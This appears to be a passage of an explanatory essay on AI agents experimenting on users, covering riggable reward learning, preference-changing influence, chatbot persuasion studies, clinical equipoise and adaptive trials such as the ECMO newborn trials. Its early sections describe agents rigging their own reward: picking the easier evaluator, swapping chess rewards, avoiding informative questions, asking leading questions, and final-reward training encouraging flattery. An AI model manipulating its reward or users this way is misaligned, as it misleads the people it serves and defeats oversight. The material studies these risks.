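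- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" whichever one it asks. The process is unriggable, because the child cannot push the expected result either way. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines its career.
- If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child can pick its career by picking a parent.

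To state this exactly, write h for a complete history of what the agent does and sees, π for its policy (its rule for choosing actions), and μ for a possible world. A process is unriggable if the average reward function it leads to,

Σₕ P(h | π)·E[R | h]

is the same for every policy π. It is uninfluenceable if there are probabilities P(R | μ) such that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ)·P(μ | h)

The goal depends only on which world the agent is in, and what the agent does and sees matters only as evidence about which world that is. This resembles Good's condition that looking must not change what the decision depends on. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the second case in the list shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the formula holds only if the probability of "banker"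 is both 1, because the mother's answer makes it certain, and 0, because the father's answer rules it out.

Riggable learning can lead an agent to throw away reward. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", as before, but asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 whichever career turns out to be right:

| Score if the right career is | Ask mother | Ask father |
|---|---|---|
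| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both rows. But an agent that asks its mother will be scored as a banker and get 9, while one that asks its father will be scored as a doctor and get 1. So the agent asks its mother, giving up a point by both standards to be scored by the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues proved that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. With any riggable process, some reshuffling of the reward functions will lead the best policy to make such a sacrifice.

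They also trained simple agents on a small grid, where the agent had to walk to a parent to ask and each step lowered its score by 0.1. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". An agent that hadn't asked treated the two careers as equally likely, so it avoided both parents and went straight to the banker's money, for an expected score of 4.9. Under the standard its parents would have given it, it scored −0.1 and could have scored 0.9. The agent avoided asking because the answer would have made its task harder, so an agent that never asks questions isn't necessarily harmless.

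An agent can still manipulate its reward when the learning process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and is normally rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gains when its opponent wins. The chance that a white victory earns the reward is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

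The sleep-watch company could create the same problem by accident. Suppose it trains its support agent by rewarding it for leaving customers satisfied, and one customer isn't sure whether she needs eight hours of sleep or is fine with six. Asking her "You feel all right on six, don't you?" is much easier than getting her to sleep eight hours. She may well say yes, so the training will favour asking the question.

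### When the person changes

In the grid experiments, Armstrong and colleagues could tell how far an agent had gone wrong because they had decided that the mother's answer was the correct one. When an agent's actions change a person's preferences, it may be unclear which of her preferences should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of a decision problem to cover such cases. In the extended model, an action can change both the outside world and the person's cognitive state, which includes her beliefs, moods and preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so she may judge the same event differently before and after the change.

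In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want to see any, and rates his first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. Over three rounds, his total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he makes them will convert him whenever there are more than two rounds. No policy is best by the standards of both the original and the later Bob, because the original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories and the later Bob would want it always to show them.

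Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that faithfully served his original ambition would talk him into becoming a poet and then keep him from quitting, even though he was unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences an AI system should serve. Each can either reward influence that people wouldn't want or be too cautious to be of much use:

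| Rule | What the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | It pays to give her preferences that are easier to satisfy, as with Bob. |
| Final reward | Her preferences at the end | Her original objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in a single round. |
| Initial reward | Her preferences at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one. It also makes the would-be poet miserable. |
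| Natural shifts reward | The preferences she would have developed without the system | It cannot aim to improve on them, and it still pushes the would-be poet. |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her preferences at each moment, provided that the system doesn't alter how they develop | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing. |
| Myopic reward | Her preferences right now, ignoring later effects | It favours clickbait, and a system that cannot plan is less useful. |
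| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and serving those preferences can still lead her away from them. |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have, none of which may judge the system worse than inaction | When those preferences conflict, as Bob's do, inaction may be the only choice left. |

The final-reward rule is close to how companies commonly train language models. People compare finished answers, and the company rewards the model for the ones they prefer. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why models flatter people. Making a system plan less far ahead gives it fewer ways to influence someone and less time to benefit from doing so, but it can also hide the long-term harm of that influence. For example, a system that counts only today's clicks isn't affected if a reader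 regrets clickbait next month.

ParetoUD is the most protective rule for the person an agent probes, but it would rule out a lot of ordinary research. A customer in the bedtime trial risks a bad week so that later customers can get better advice. Unless she would care enough about those customers under all the preferences she might come to have, the trial is worse for her than inaction under at least one of those preferences. Even a ten-second question violates the rule if only other people benefit from her answer.

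The comparison itself has problems. "Inaction" is hard to define for a support agent, since ignoring a customer also affects her. The model also cannot directly represent a person's wishes about her own wishes, such as wanting to stop craving sugar. And the mathematics does not distinguish good influence from bad. If Bob dreaded his first swimming lesson and loved the rest, the numbers could be exactly the same as in a case of bad influence, even though most people would be glad that someone took him to the pool.

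Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. They point out that people help one another acceptably without any theory of which of a friend's changing preferences to follow.

### Experiments with language models

In recent experiments, people's attitudes have changed as they talked with language models, though the cause is not always clear. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot kept summaries of earlier conversations with some participants, had profiles of others drawn from a long questionnaire, and had no personal information about the rest.

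People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, at about the same rate. They also became more accepting of people who share intimate information with chatbots or look to them for care and friendship. People whose chatbot had memory or had no personal information about them became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. Those whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts.

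Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it cannot show how their attitudes would have changed over five days without one. The participants also answered questions every day about how close they felt to the chatbot, which may itself have changed their attitudes. Akbulut and colleagues took their final measurements just after the fifth conversation, so some of the changes may have faded soon afterwards.

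While reading the transcripts of their two-day pilot with 119 people, the researchers noticed a different problem. The model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they rewrote its instructions before the main study. If an agent decides to run a test in the middle of a task, there may be nobody reading its transcripts to notice such a problem.

A balanced conversation can also change people's minds. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. Opinions changed among 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 33% of those whose chatbot always agreed, and 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced. The groups were small, and only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. Some people might have changed their minds just by thinking about the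 topic.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested the wording of questions more directly in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method in which people compare pairs of outputs and software infers a reward function from their choices. In the study, people compared short routes taken by a vehicle that earned points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. One route might have more points so far, while the other showed better decisions. If the software treats people's choices as judgments about points when they are really judging decisions, it will infer the wrong reward function.

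Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the scoring the same and changed only the question. In some settings this moved people's choices significantly towards the standard the researchers had picked, but in others it did not. Training people to use the standard, or showing them its calculated values, worked more reliably. The researchers wanted better data and were trying to change how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. But an agent that could choose its own wording could use the same method to get whichever answer was easiest to satisfy.

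People also adjust to the models they use. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites lab experiments in which users rewrote their prompts to get better results and became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. These findings make the loss of trust in the earlier bedtime example more plausible. Customers may also learn to respond differently, so an agent's record of their responses from last month may be out of date.

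### Limits on asking

One proposed limit is to fix in advance what will count as an answer. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximize the reward written in an envelope. The agent can't affect a reward that somebody wrote an hour ago, but if somebody will write it an hour from now, the agent can write its own first. We could instead tell the agent to maximize whatever somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. It could still write in the envelope, but that would give it no information about what would otherwise have been there. Armstrong and colleagues show that this approach can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

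Developers have to get a lot right beforehand, including what "asking" means. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so protecting the process from the agent also makes it harder for people to correct.

Both safe envelopes also resemble rules that Carroll and colleagues found inadequate. The envelope from an hour ago works like the initial-reward rule, so it holds a customer to whatever she wanted on the day she signed up. The hypothetical one works like the natural-shifts rule, so it cannot credit an agent with helping her to want something better. These limits are probably acceptable for an agent that gives advice about bedtimes, but they would defeat much of the purpose of a tutor or therapist.

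Another proposal is to word questions neutrally. Developers can remove leading questions like "You feel all right on six, don't you?", but no question is completely neutral, because every question draws attention to something. In the Philippines, six questions about insurance may have been enough to do this. Wood and colleagues describe research in which asking people whether they intended to avoid fatty food affected them more than asking whether they intended to eat it, and it is hard to say which version is neutral. Asking nothing isn't neutral either, since a family that nobody asks about insurance may go on neglecting it.

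The objection is correct, but some wordings can still be worse than others. A developer can give different wordings to random groups, ask another group nothing, and compare how the groups behave. But an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.06 would require about 4,400 people per group, so the developer would have to probe thousands of people to check whether a probe is harmless.

It may be easier to stop the agent from choosing the question. The child in Armstrong and colleagues' example could rig its career because it chose which parent to ask. If a coin toss picked the parent and the child had to ask, the child couldn't steer the result, even if the parents disagreed and neither was neutral. Similarly, a company could write several versions of a question and have separate software pick one at random. It would have to require the agent to ask that version, because an agent might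 otherwise avoid asking, as one did on the grid. The answers might still be biased, but the agent couldn't choose the bias. It could still influence the customer by what it said before the question.

A person can also consent to influence, as when she hires a coach to make her enjoy running. Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant has to override one of her two requests. Approval after the influence is worth less than approval before it, because the influence may have produced the approval, as it would if Bob approved of his own conversion. But nobody can be sure beforehand what a person will come to want, and telling her that a question may change her behaviour might also change it.

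*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares AI models' influence on opinions with a kind of influence that many people already accept, instead of trying to prevent influence. In a deliberative poll, people read balanced material about a public issue and discuss it, and organizers measure how their opinions change. The benchmark tests whether talking with an AI model changes opinions in a similar way. If it does, that is some evidence that the model is informing people and not just pushing them. A control group chatted with a model about travel, to separate the effect of discussing an issue from the effect of merely using a chatbot.

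This standard could be useful for public policy questions, where deliberative polls exist. It is less helpful for questions about private preferences, such as whether a particular customer should be content with six hours of sleep, because nobody has held deliberative polls on them.

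## When may someone be given an option that could be worse for them?

Even if the sleep-watch company's agent is sure customers want to sleep better, it can find out whether routine B works better than routine A only by giving B to people who may sleep worse with it.

Doctors face the same problem whenever they test a treatment. A patient who takes a new drug and recovers might have recovered anyway, so researchers need a control group of similar patients who get something else. They assign patients to the groups at random so that a doctor can't steer the healthier ones towards the drug she believes in. But a doctor owes each patient the best care she can give, and random assignment prevents her from choosing the treatment she thinks is best. Nardini (2014), in *The ethics of clinical trials*, traces the difficulty to participants bearing the risks of a trial while other people stand to gain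 from its results. Until the 1970s, she adds, the investigator alone judged whether a study was legitimate.

### When the doctor doesn't know

In *Medical Experimentation* (1974), the legal scholar Charles Fried argued that a doctor may choose between treatments at random only if she is genuinely uncertain which is better for her patient, a state he called equipoise. If she has no preference, choosing at random doesn't put the patient at any disadvantage that the doctor could have foreseen. Fried also thought that the patient had to know the choice was random. His main complaint about the trials of his day was that doctors ran them without informed consent.

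Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that hardly any doctor could meet Fried's condition for long. Someone who designs a trial usually suspects that the new treatment is better. Even if she starts with no preference, the results will soon lead her to favor one treatment, since the first pair of patients counts as much statistically as the last. Scruples of this kind had already contributed to the failure of a breast cancer trial, whose organizers could not enroll enough patients and blamed much of the shortfall on investigators who weren't in equipoise.

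Freedman also rejected the solutions that others had proposed. He thought that a doctor who agrees not to look at the results so far is like one who doesn't phone the laboratory for a patient's test results. The statistician Paul Meier had suggested that most people would give up a modest expected benefit so that others could learn something, but Freedman doubted that enough very ill patients would. The philosopher Don Marquis had wondered whether medicine needed an ethics that justified conscripting people for research. Freedman replied that conscription might keep trials going but would hardly justify them. A company that tests advice on its customers without telling them is more or less conscripting them for research.

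Fried's condition is even harder for a machine to meet. A doctor can be vaguely undecided, but an agent that keeps numerical estimates will rarely have two that are exactly equal. Suppose it starts with no data on A or B and treats every possible success rate as equally likely, so it estimates that each routine will help half of its customers. If the first customer to try B sleeps well, its estimate for B rises to two thirds, and it is no longer in equipoise. It must then give B to everyone until its estimate for B falls below its estimate for A. This is the greedy rule again, which can abandon the better routine after a little bad luck.

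### When the experts disagree

Freedman's solution was to look for uncertainty in the profession instead of the individual doctor. Under what he called clinical equipoise, a trial may begin if expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, or soon will. Researchers must also design the trial so that, if it succeeds, its results will convince the doctors who turn out to be wrong.

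The investigators may strongly prefer one treatment. Freedman imagines an ethics committee asking them whether they would want treatment B for their own families. Even if they say yes, he thinks the trial can go ahead. He argues that doctors are licensed for learning what the profession knows, not for guessing well, so a preference that wouldn't convince their colleagues has no moral weight. It is also largely luck that the patient is seeing a doctor who prefers B and not an equally competent one who prefers A. If the doctor has a decided preference, not just a hunch, she may have a duty to tell the patient about it and to add that her colleagues disagree.

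Some trials fail Freedman's test. No experts supported the quack cancer remedy Laetrile, so he thought testing it would be unethical, however hard its supporters pressed for a trial. He had a similar objection to trials run under such artificial conditions that practising doctors couldn't use the results.

The philosopher Alex John London has argued that the experts don't have to be evenly divided. He co-wrote *Rejoinder* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2026), part of a dispute over whether trials may shift the odds of assignment as results come in. It gives the example of a treatment that 40% of experts favor. Those experts may ethically give it to every patient they see, so it can't be wrong to give a patient some chance of getting it. In an earlier paper, London accepts any odds among treatments that a patient could properly be given for certain. Sim (2019) quotes this view in *Outcome-adaptive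 randomization in clinical trials* and finds it persuasive.

Sleep medicine has experts, so the support agent could follow London's rule. If some sleep doctors recommend A and others recommend B, the agent may assign either at random, in any proportion. But if the agent made up B in the middle of a conversation, no experts recommend it, because they have never heard of it. The company would first have to show B to sleep experts.

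Freedman's point about luck applies less well to an AI system. Doctors differ, so a patient who sees one with an odd preference might easily have seen one without it. When a single agent advises a million people, the same preference shapes the advice they all get. That seems to be a reason to hold the agent to the range of expert opinion more strictly than a doctor.

### Is research a kind of treatment?

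In *A Critique of Clinical Equipoise* (2003), the bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argue that equipoise mistakenly applies the rules of treatment to research, which has different rules. A doctor treats a patient for the patient's sake, while a researcher studies a group of people to learn something that will help others. Patients in trials often miss this difference and assume that somebody chose their treatment for them personally, an error known as the therapeutic misconception. Miller and Brody accuse defenders of equipoise of much the same error, because equipoise matters only if researchers owe their participants what doctors owe their patients.

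Miller and Brody would ask instead whether a study exploits the people in it. Participants should give informed consent, and researchers should keep the risks low and in proportion to what others stand to learn. Take a trial that compares a new hay fever pill with a placebo. Effective pills already exist, so no expert would recommend the placebo, and Freedman's rule forbids the trial. Miller and Brody's rule could allow it, since the volunteers risk only more sneezing. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research, is closer to Miller and Brody's rule. The version that Nardini quotes permits a placebo for compelling scientific reasons if it doesn't expose patients to serious or irreversible harm.

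Defenders of equipoise can reply that many participants are ill people who were invited to join by their own doctor, and that she remains their doctor during the trial. London's version may not need the doctor's duty, because it requires that nobody get care that every reasonable expert would advise against, and we could demand that of a researcher or a company too. Evans and London, in *Equipoise and the Criteria for Reasonable Action*, also value equipoise as a standard for when to start and stop a trial. A limit on risk helps less with deciding when to stop, because the sneezing is no worse on the last day than on the first. But Miller and Brody could say that once the answer is known, the trial has no remaining benefit to justify even the sneezing.

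Equipoise is hardest to apply to procedures that aren't treatment, such as an extra blood sample for research, because no doctor would recommend one for the patient's own good. The bioethicist Charles Weijer therefore evaluates the parts of a study separately, applying equipoise to the treatments and a limit on risk to everything else.

Many of an agent's probes are like the blood sample. Like the ParetoUD rule, a strict equipoise rule would forbid even a ten-second question asked only for other customers' benefit. Miller and Brody's rule sensibly allows it, but works less well for bedtime advice. A patient in a trial has signed a form saying she is in a study, whereas the customer came for help and naturally thinks the agent chose the routine for her, so the company itself has created the therapeutic misconception. The agent should either tell her it is comparing two routines and doesn't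 know which is better, or treat her as a doctor treats a patient.

### Evidence that no expert has seen

An agent may have better evidence than the experts. Suppose sleep doctors are split between routines A and B, but the agent has given each one to 450 customers, and A helped 60% of them while B helped 50%. If the routines were equally good, luck would produce a gap that large only about once in 400 comparisons. The doctors still disagree because they haven't seen the results. May the agent go on giving B to half of its customers?

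On Freedman's account, a company probably can't justify prolonging a trial by keeping its results to itself. He thought that equipoise ends when the people who hold the results believe that no open-minded clinician who saw them would still favor the losing treatment, even if other clinicians haven't seen them yet.

Waiting for outside experts to review the results would also harm people. If 10,000 customers a day ask for advice and half of them get B, each day of delay means about 500 fewer people helped. A month's review would mean 15,000 fewer. Medical opinion often takes years to change, and a busy agent could collect a whole trial's worth of data in a day or two. The company would do better to agree with the experts beforehand on what result would convince them, and to have the agent stop when it gets that result.

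A language model might also prefer B because of its training, without being able to give a reason. This is more like a doctor's hunch, which Freedman would ignore. The agent shouldn't use such a preference as grounds to refuse to compare A with B, or to skip the comparison and give everyone B. The second mistake is probably more likely.

### Trials on one person

Sometimes the person who bears the risk is also the one who benefits. In a single-patient trial, someone with a long-term condition takes two treatments in random order over several rounds, ideally without knowing which is which. She then keeps the one that worked better for her. The method suits treatments that act and wear off quickly. It resembles the crossover trials that Nardini describes, in which patients switch between a drug and a placebo at set times, but those trials aim to learn about patients in general.

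Equipoise matters much less here. Even a doctor who expects A to work better can offer to try B, because the patient gets the benefit if the doctor is wrong. Suppose a customer now follows A, and B is equally likely to give her one more good night a week or one fewer. She tries each for four weeks, and we assume that is enough to show which is better. If B is worse, she loses four good nights and goes back to A. If B is better, she gains four during the trial and 44 over the rest of the year. On average she gains 22 good nights, and we don't have to weigh her sleep against anyone else's.

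This justification holds only while the trial is for her benefit. One test is whether the agent would run the same trial if she were its only customer. If eight weeks would be enough for her purposes but the agent continues for twelve because the company wants more data, the last four weeks are research for other people's benefit. She should also know that she is in a trial, since she is the one who knows whether she has an exam next month. Some bedtime advice may be unsuitable for this kind of trial because a new habit can continue after the advice changes. If a few weeks on B teach her to put her phone away, she will also sleep better when she returns to A.

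### Choices that have no experts

Nobody is an expert on whether a reply about a broken watch strap should begin with an apology. A rule that allows a test whenever experts haven't agreed on the better option would therefore allow every wording, even rude ones, while a rule that requires some experts to recommend each option would exclude every wording, even the one the company already uses.

The company could ask the nearest thing it has to an expert community, perhaps its support staff, which option they prefer. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* reports a similar survey of 75 clinicians in Pakistan, 35 of whom were involved in a trial of talking therapy for young people who self-harm. The survey asked which treatment they preferred, to find out whether they were uncertain as a group.

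But wording is largely a matter of taste, and customers rather than staff have to read the replies, so customers are probably the best people to ask about it. Nardini notes that even in medicine the patients' own indifference may count, because few patients are indifferent between an operation and a pill.

### What people object to

Customers may object to a test even if they would accept each option being tested. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some read that he had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, others that he put them on posters, and others that he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to see which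 worked better. On a scale where 5 meant "very appropriate", the average rating was 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the experiment.

The effect was similar when the options were two approved blood pressure drugs called only "drug A" and "drug B", which gave people no reason to prefer either. It was smaller when patients at a walk-in clinic already got whichever drug the available doctor happened to prescribe. Healthcare workers reacted much as other people did. In the four experiments where Meyer and colleagues analyzed people's explanations, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone, though nobody had asked those patients either.

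Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Critical condition*. In six studies, people judged either a company's policy or an experiment that tested it. When they accepted all of the policies, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes or a lack of consent. When they found a policy unacceptable, they disliked the experiment too, but less than the policy itself. Simonsohn gives an example in Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*. People don't mind if an employer tests paying staff €5 to go to the gym, but they do mind if it tests fining those who stay away, because they dislike the fine.

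The same three researchers also thought that Meyer and colleagues had made the wrong comparison. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) imagine a group in which 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. Each dessert is unacceptable to 30% of the group, but a random choice between them is unacceptable to 60%, even though none of them dislikes experiments. Meyer and colleagues' scenario about self-driving cars fits this explanation well. Of the people who read about each option, 11.5% objected to one policy, 19% to the other, and 28% to the test. Each participant had seen only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues simulated how the same person would have rated both policies. Across seven scenarios, the experiments had an average rating of 3.48, almost the same as the 3.44 for people's less-liked policy. They excluded the hospital and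 drug scenarios because they thought that the descriptions of the experiments raised extra worries, such as a doctor running a trial without oversight.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the test, so no simulation was needed. On average, people rated the test lower than their own less-liked policy in four of the five scenarios, all but the one about self-driving cars. Overall, 24% objected to the test but to neither policy. Although 44% ranked the test as the worst of the three options, 37% ranked it as the best.

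This is good evidence that some people dislike experiments as such, at least in short written scenarios. Researchers disagree about how general the dislike is. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes an attempt by Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis to check the earlier findings. They concluded that experiment aversion was neither generalizable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) thought this conclusion was much too strong, since the participants may just have stopped paying attention to long descriptions of hospitals.

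People's aversion to an experiment also seems to depend on what it tests. For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% rated the experiment below both of the options it compared. Aversion was lowest for trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because it was clear that doctors did not yet know the answer.

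*Critical condition* advises companies to test only options that users would accept if everyone got them, and to survey users beforehand if they aren't sure. Such a survey could also substitute for expert opinion on the wording of replies. Simonsohn adds that companies shouldn't be afraid to tell users about their tests. Heck and colleagues' results suggest that he is too optimistic, and that a sizeable minority will object even to a test of two harmless options.

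That gives a company a reason to test in secret, which Meyer and colleagues warn against, or not to test at all. They describe how the education company Pearson tested encouraging messages in its teaching software. The test drew public criticism, but it showed that students attempted more problems without the messages. If Pearson had followed its instincts instead of testing, it might have given everyone the messages without any complaints. Still, a company can't dismiss objections just because they seem inconsistent. If customers discover a secret test and stop following the agent's advice, that advice can't improve their sleep, even if their objections are unreasonable. An agent that openly says nobody knows which routine is better may meet less resistance, as the COVID-19 trials did, though none of these studies tested an AI agent saying so.

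### What equipoise leaves out

Where experts exist, London's rule is fairly easy to apply to machines. The company can give the agent a list of options that at least some experts would recommend, and not let the agent add to it. Freedman's requirement that a trial be able to settle a question may matter even more for agents than for doctors, because an agent can run a tiny test without planning it. Suppose A helps 60% of customers, and B is equally likely to help 60% or 80%. If the agent tries B on three customers and all of them sleep well, the probability that B is the better routine rises only from 50% to 70%. An agent that does this during another task and then forgets the result has put three people at risk for very little information.

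But equipoise doesn't limit how much harm the worse option can do. Experts can be divided between two options even when one has a small chance of disaster. Equipoise also applies to only one comparison at a time. Few patients are in more than one or two trials, but a customer could be in fifty of an agent's tests at once, each acceptable to experts. If each test has an independent 1% chance of giving her a bad week, she has about a 40% chance of at least one. An agent therefore also needs a limit on risk, like the one Miller and Brody proposed for research, and it should cover all the agent's tests on the same person. To enforce it, the company would have to know which of the agent's actions were tests.

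## Do adaptive trials spare their participants?

Equipoise, or real disagreement among experts, can justify starting a trial, but results arrive while the trial is still running. If routine B is ahead after 50 customers, it seems wrong to keep giving A to half of the rest. One response is to keep assigning treatments at random but raise the probability of whichever one is doing better so far, by a rule the researchers fixed in advance. Statisticians call this response-adaptive randomization. A trial that uses it is one kind of adaptive trial. In other kinds, researchers may drop a treatment, recruit more people or stop early based on the trial's data so far.

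William Thompson proposed the first such rule in 1933. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, he was worried about "sacrificing patients" to the inferior treatment. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that medical researchers argued about the idea for decades and seldom used it, while software developers eagerly adopted it because it improved their systems' performance.

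### How Thompson sampling shifts the odds

With two bedtime routines, Thompson sampling makes the chance of giving B equal to the current probability that B is better:

P(next customer gets B) = P(p_B > p_A | results so far)

where p_A and p_B are the routines' unknown success rates. Suppose the sleep-watch company's agent has no data and treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the first customer has a 50% chance of getting B. She gets it and sleeps well. High success rates for B are now more likely than low ones, in proportion to the rate b itself, which gives a probability density of 2b. The agent still knows nothing about A, so the chance that A's rate is below b is simply b. Averaging over every possible b gives

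P(p_B > p_A) = ∫₀¹ 2b · b db = 2/3

The next customer therefore has a 67% chance of getting B. Here is how the odds might move over the first five customers:

| Customer | Chance of getting B | Routine given | Result | Next customer's chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | B | Slept well | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | B | Slept well | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | A | Slept badly | 90% |
| 4 | 90% | B | Slept badly | 80% |
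| 5 | 80% | A | Slept well | 63% |

B has helped two customers out of three and A one out of two. That is very little evidence, yet the odds reached nine to one along the way. Some statisticians damp these swings by taking the square root of each routine's probability and rescaling the two to add to 100%, which would have turned 90% into 75%. The odds also settle as results accumulate. If A had helped 270 of 450 customers and B 225 of 450, as in the earlier example, Thompson sampling would give B to only about one customer in 800.

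### Three trials of life support for newborns

The best-known test of shifting odds involved extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO). A machine drains a patient's blood, adds oxygen and pumps it back, so that damaged lungs can rest. Doctors at three medical centers had used it on 55 dying newborns over nine years, and 56% had survived. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) reports the trial, which took place at the University of Michigan. The researchers wanted to randomize treatment but didn't want to withhold the machine from half the infants. They expected about 90% of infants to survive with it and 10% without.

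They used a rule that works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, and the statistician draws a ball for each infant and puts it back. If an infant survives on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment, an ECMO ball goes in. If an infant dies on ECMO or survives on conventional treatment, a conventional ball goes in. The drawing ends once ten balls of one kind have gone in, and every later infant gets the treatment that did better. The trial went like this:

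| Infant | Balls in the urn (ECMO : conventional) | Chance of ECMO | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 50% | ECMO | Survived |
| 2 | 2 : 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | 75% | ECMO | Survived |
| 4 | 4 : 1 | 80% | ECMO | Survived |
| 5 | 5 : 1 | 83% | ECMO | Survived |
| 6 | 6 : 1 | 86% | ECMO | Survived |
| 7 | 7 : 1 | 88% | ECMO | Survived |
| 8 | 8 : 1 | 89% | ECMO | Survived |
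| 9 | 9 : 1 | 90% | ECMO | Survived |
| 10 | 10 : 1 | 91% | ECMO | Survived |
| 11 and 12 | No draw | 100% | ECMO | Survived |

The abstract describes all 11 ECMO infants as randomly chosen, but the tenth ball was added after the tenth infant, so only nine were randomly assigned. "Survived" meant leaving hospital. By the time the article appeared, three of the 11 had died, including one who had bled into the brain while on the machine. The trial had counted all three as successes when updating the urn, because the method could use only outcomes known within days.

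The trial left one infant to compare with 11, and he was the sickest in the study. Such an uneven split wasn't especially unlikely. If every infant on ECMO was going to live and every other infant was going to die, the urn would give the first infant a 1-in-2 chance of conventional treatment, the second a 1-in-3 chance, and so on to 1 in 11 for the tenth. Out of ten infants, an average of two would get conventional treatment, and there would be a 36% chance that at most one did. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three balls of each kind. With three, the 36% would have fallen to 13%, but on average one more infant would have got the treatment they expected to fail.

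Doctors in Boston didn't think the result justified using ECMO routinely. In *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (1989), the statistician James Ware describes the trial they ran instead. They assigned infants to ECMO or conventional treatment at even odds until four had died on one of the treatments, then gave every later infant the other. Four of the ten infants given conventional treatment died, while all nine given ECMO survived. The next 20 infants all got ECMO, and 19 survived.

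Doctors still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, and this prompted the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996). Newborns either went to one of five ECMO centres to be considered for the machine or stayed in intensive care where they were. The organizers stopped early, as Bembea, Hoskote and Guerguerian (2018) recount in *Pediatric ECMO Research*, because more infants were surviving in the ECMO group. These were the deaths in each trial:

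| Trial | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1985 (before leaving hospital) | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Boston, 1989, even odds | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Boston, 1989, ECMO for all | 1 of 20 | – |
| UK, 1996 | 30 of 93 | 54 of 92 |

### What the urn saved and what it cost

If Bartlett and colleagues had split their ten randomized infants evenly, five would have had conventional treatment instead of one. At the survival rates they expected, using the urn saved about three lives. At the death rates in the randomized part of the Boston trial, it saved between one and two.

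The later harms are harder to count. If the 92 infants in the UK control group had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 more of them would have lived. A more convincing first trial might have persuaded British doctors to adopt ECMO years earlier, which would have benefited many infants outside the trial too. But it would be unfair to attribute all of this to the urn, because the Boston trial, which came between the first trial and the UK one, didn't settle the matter either.

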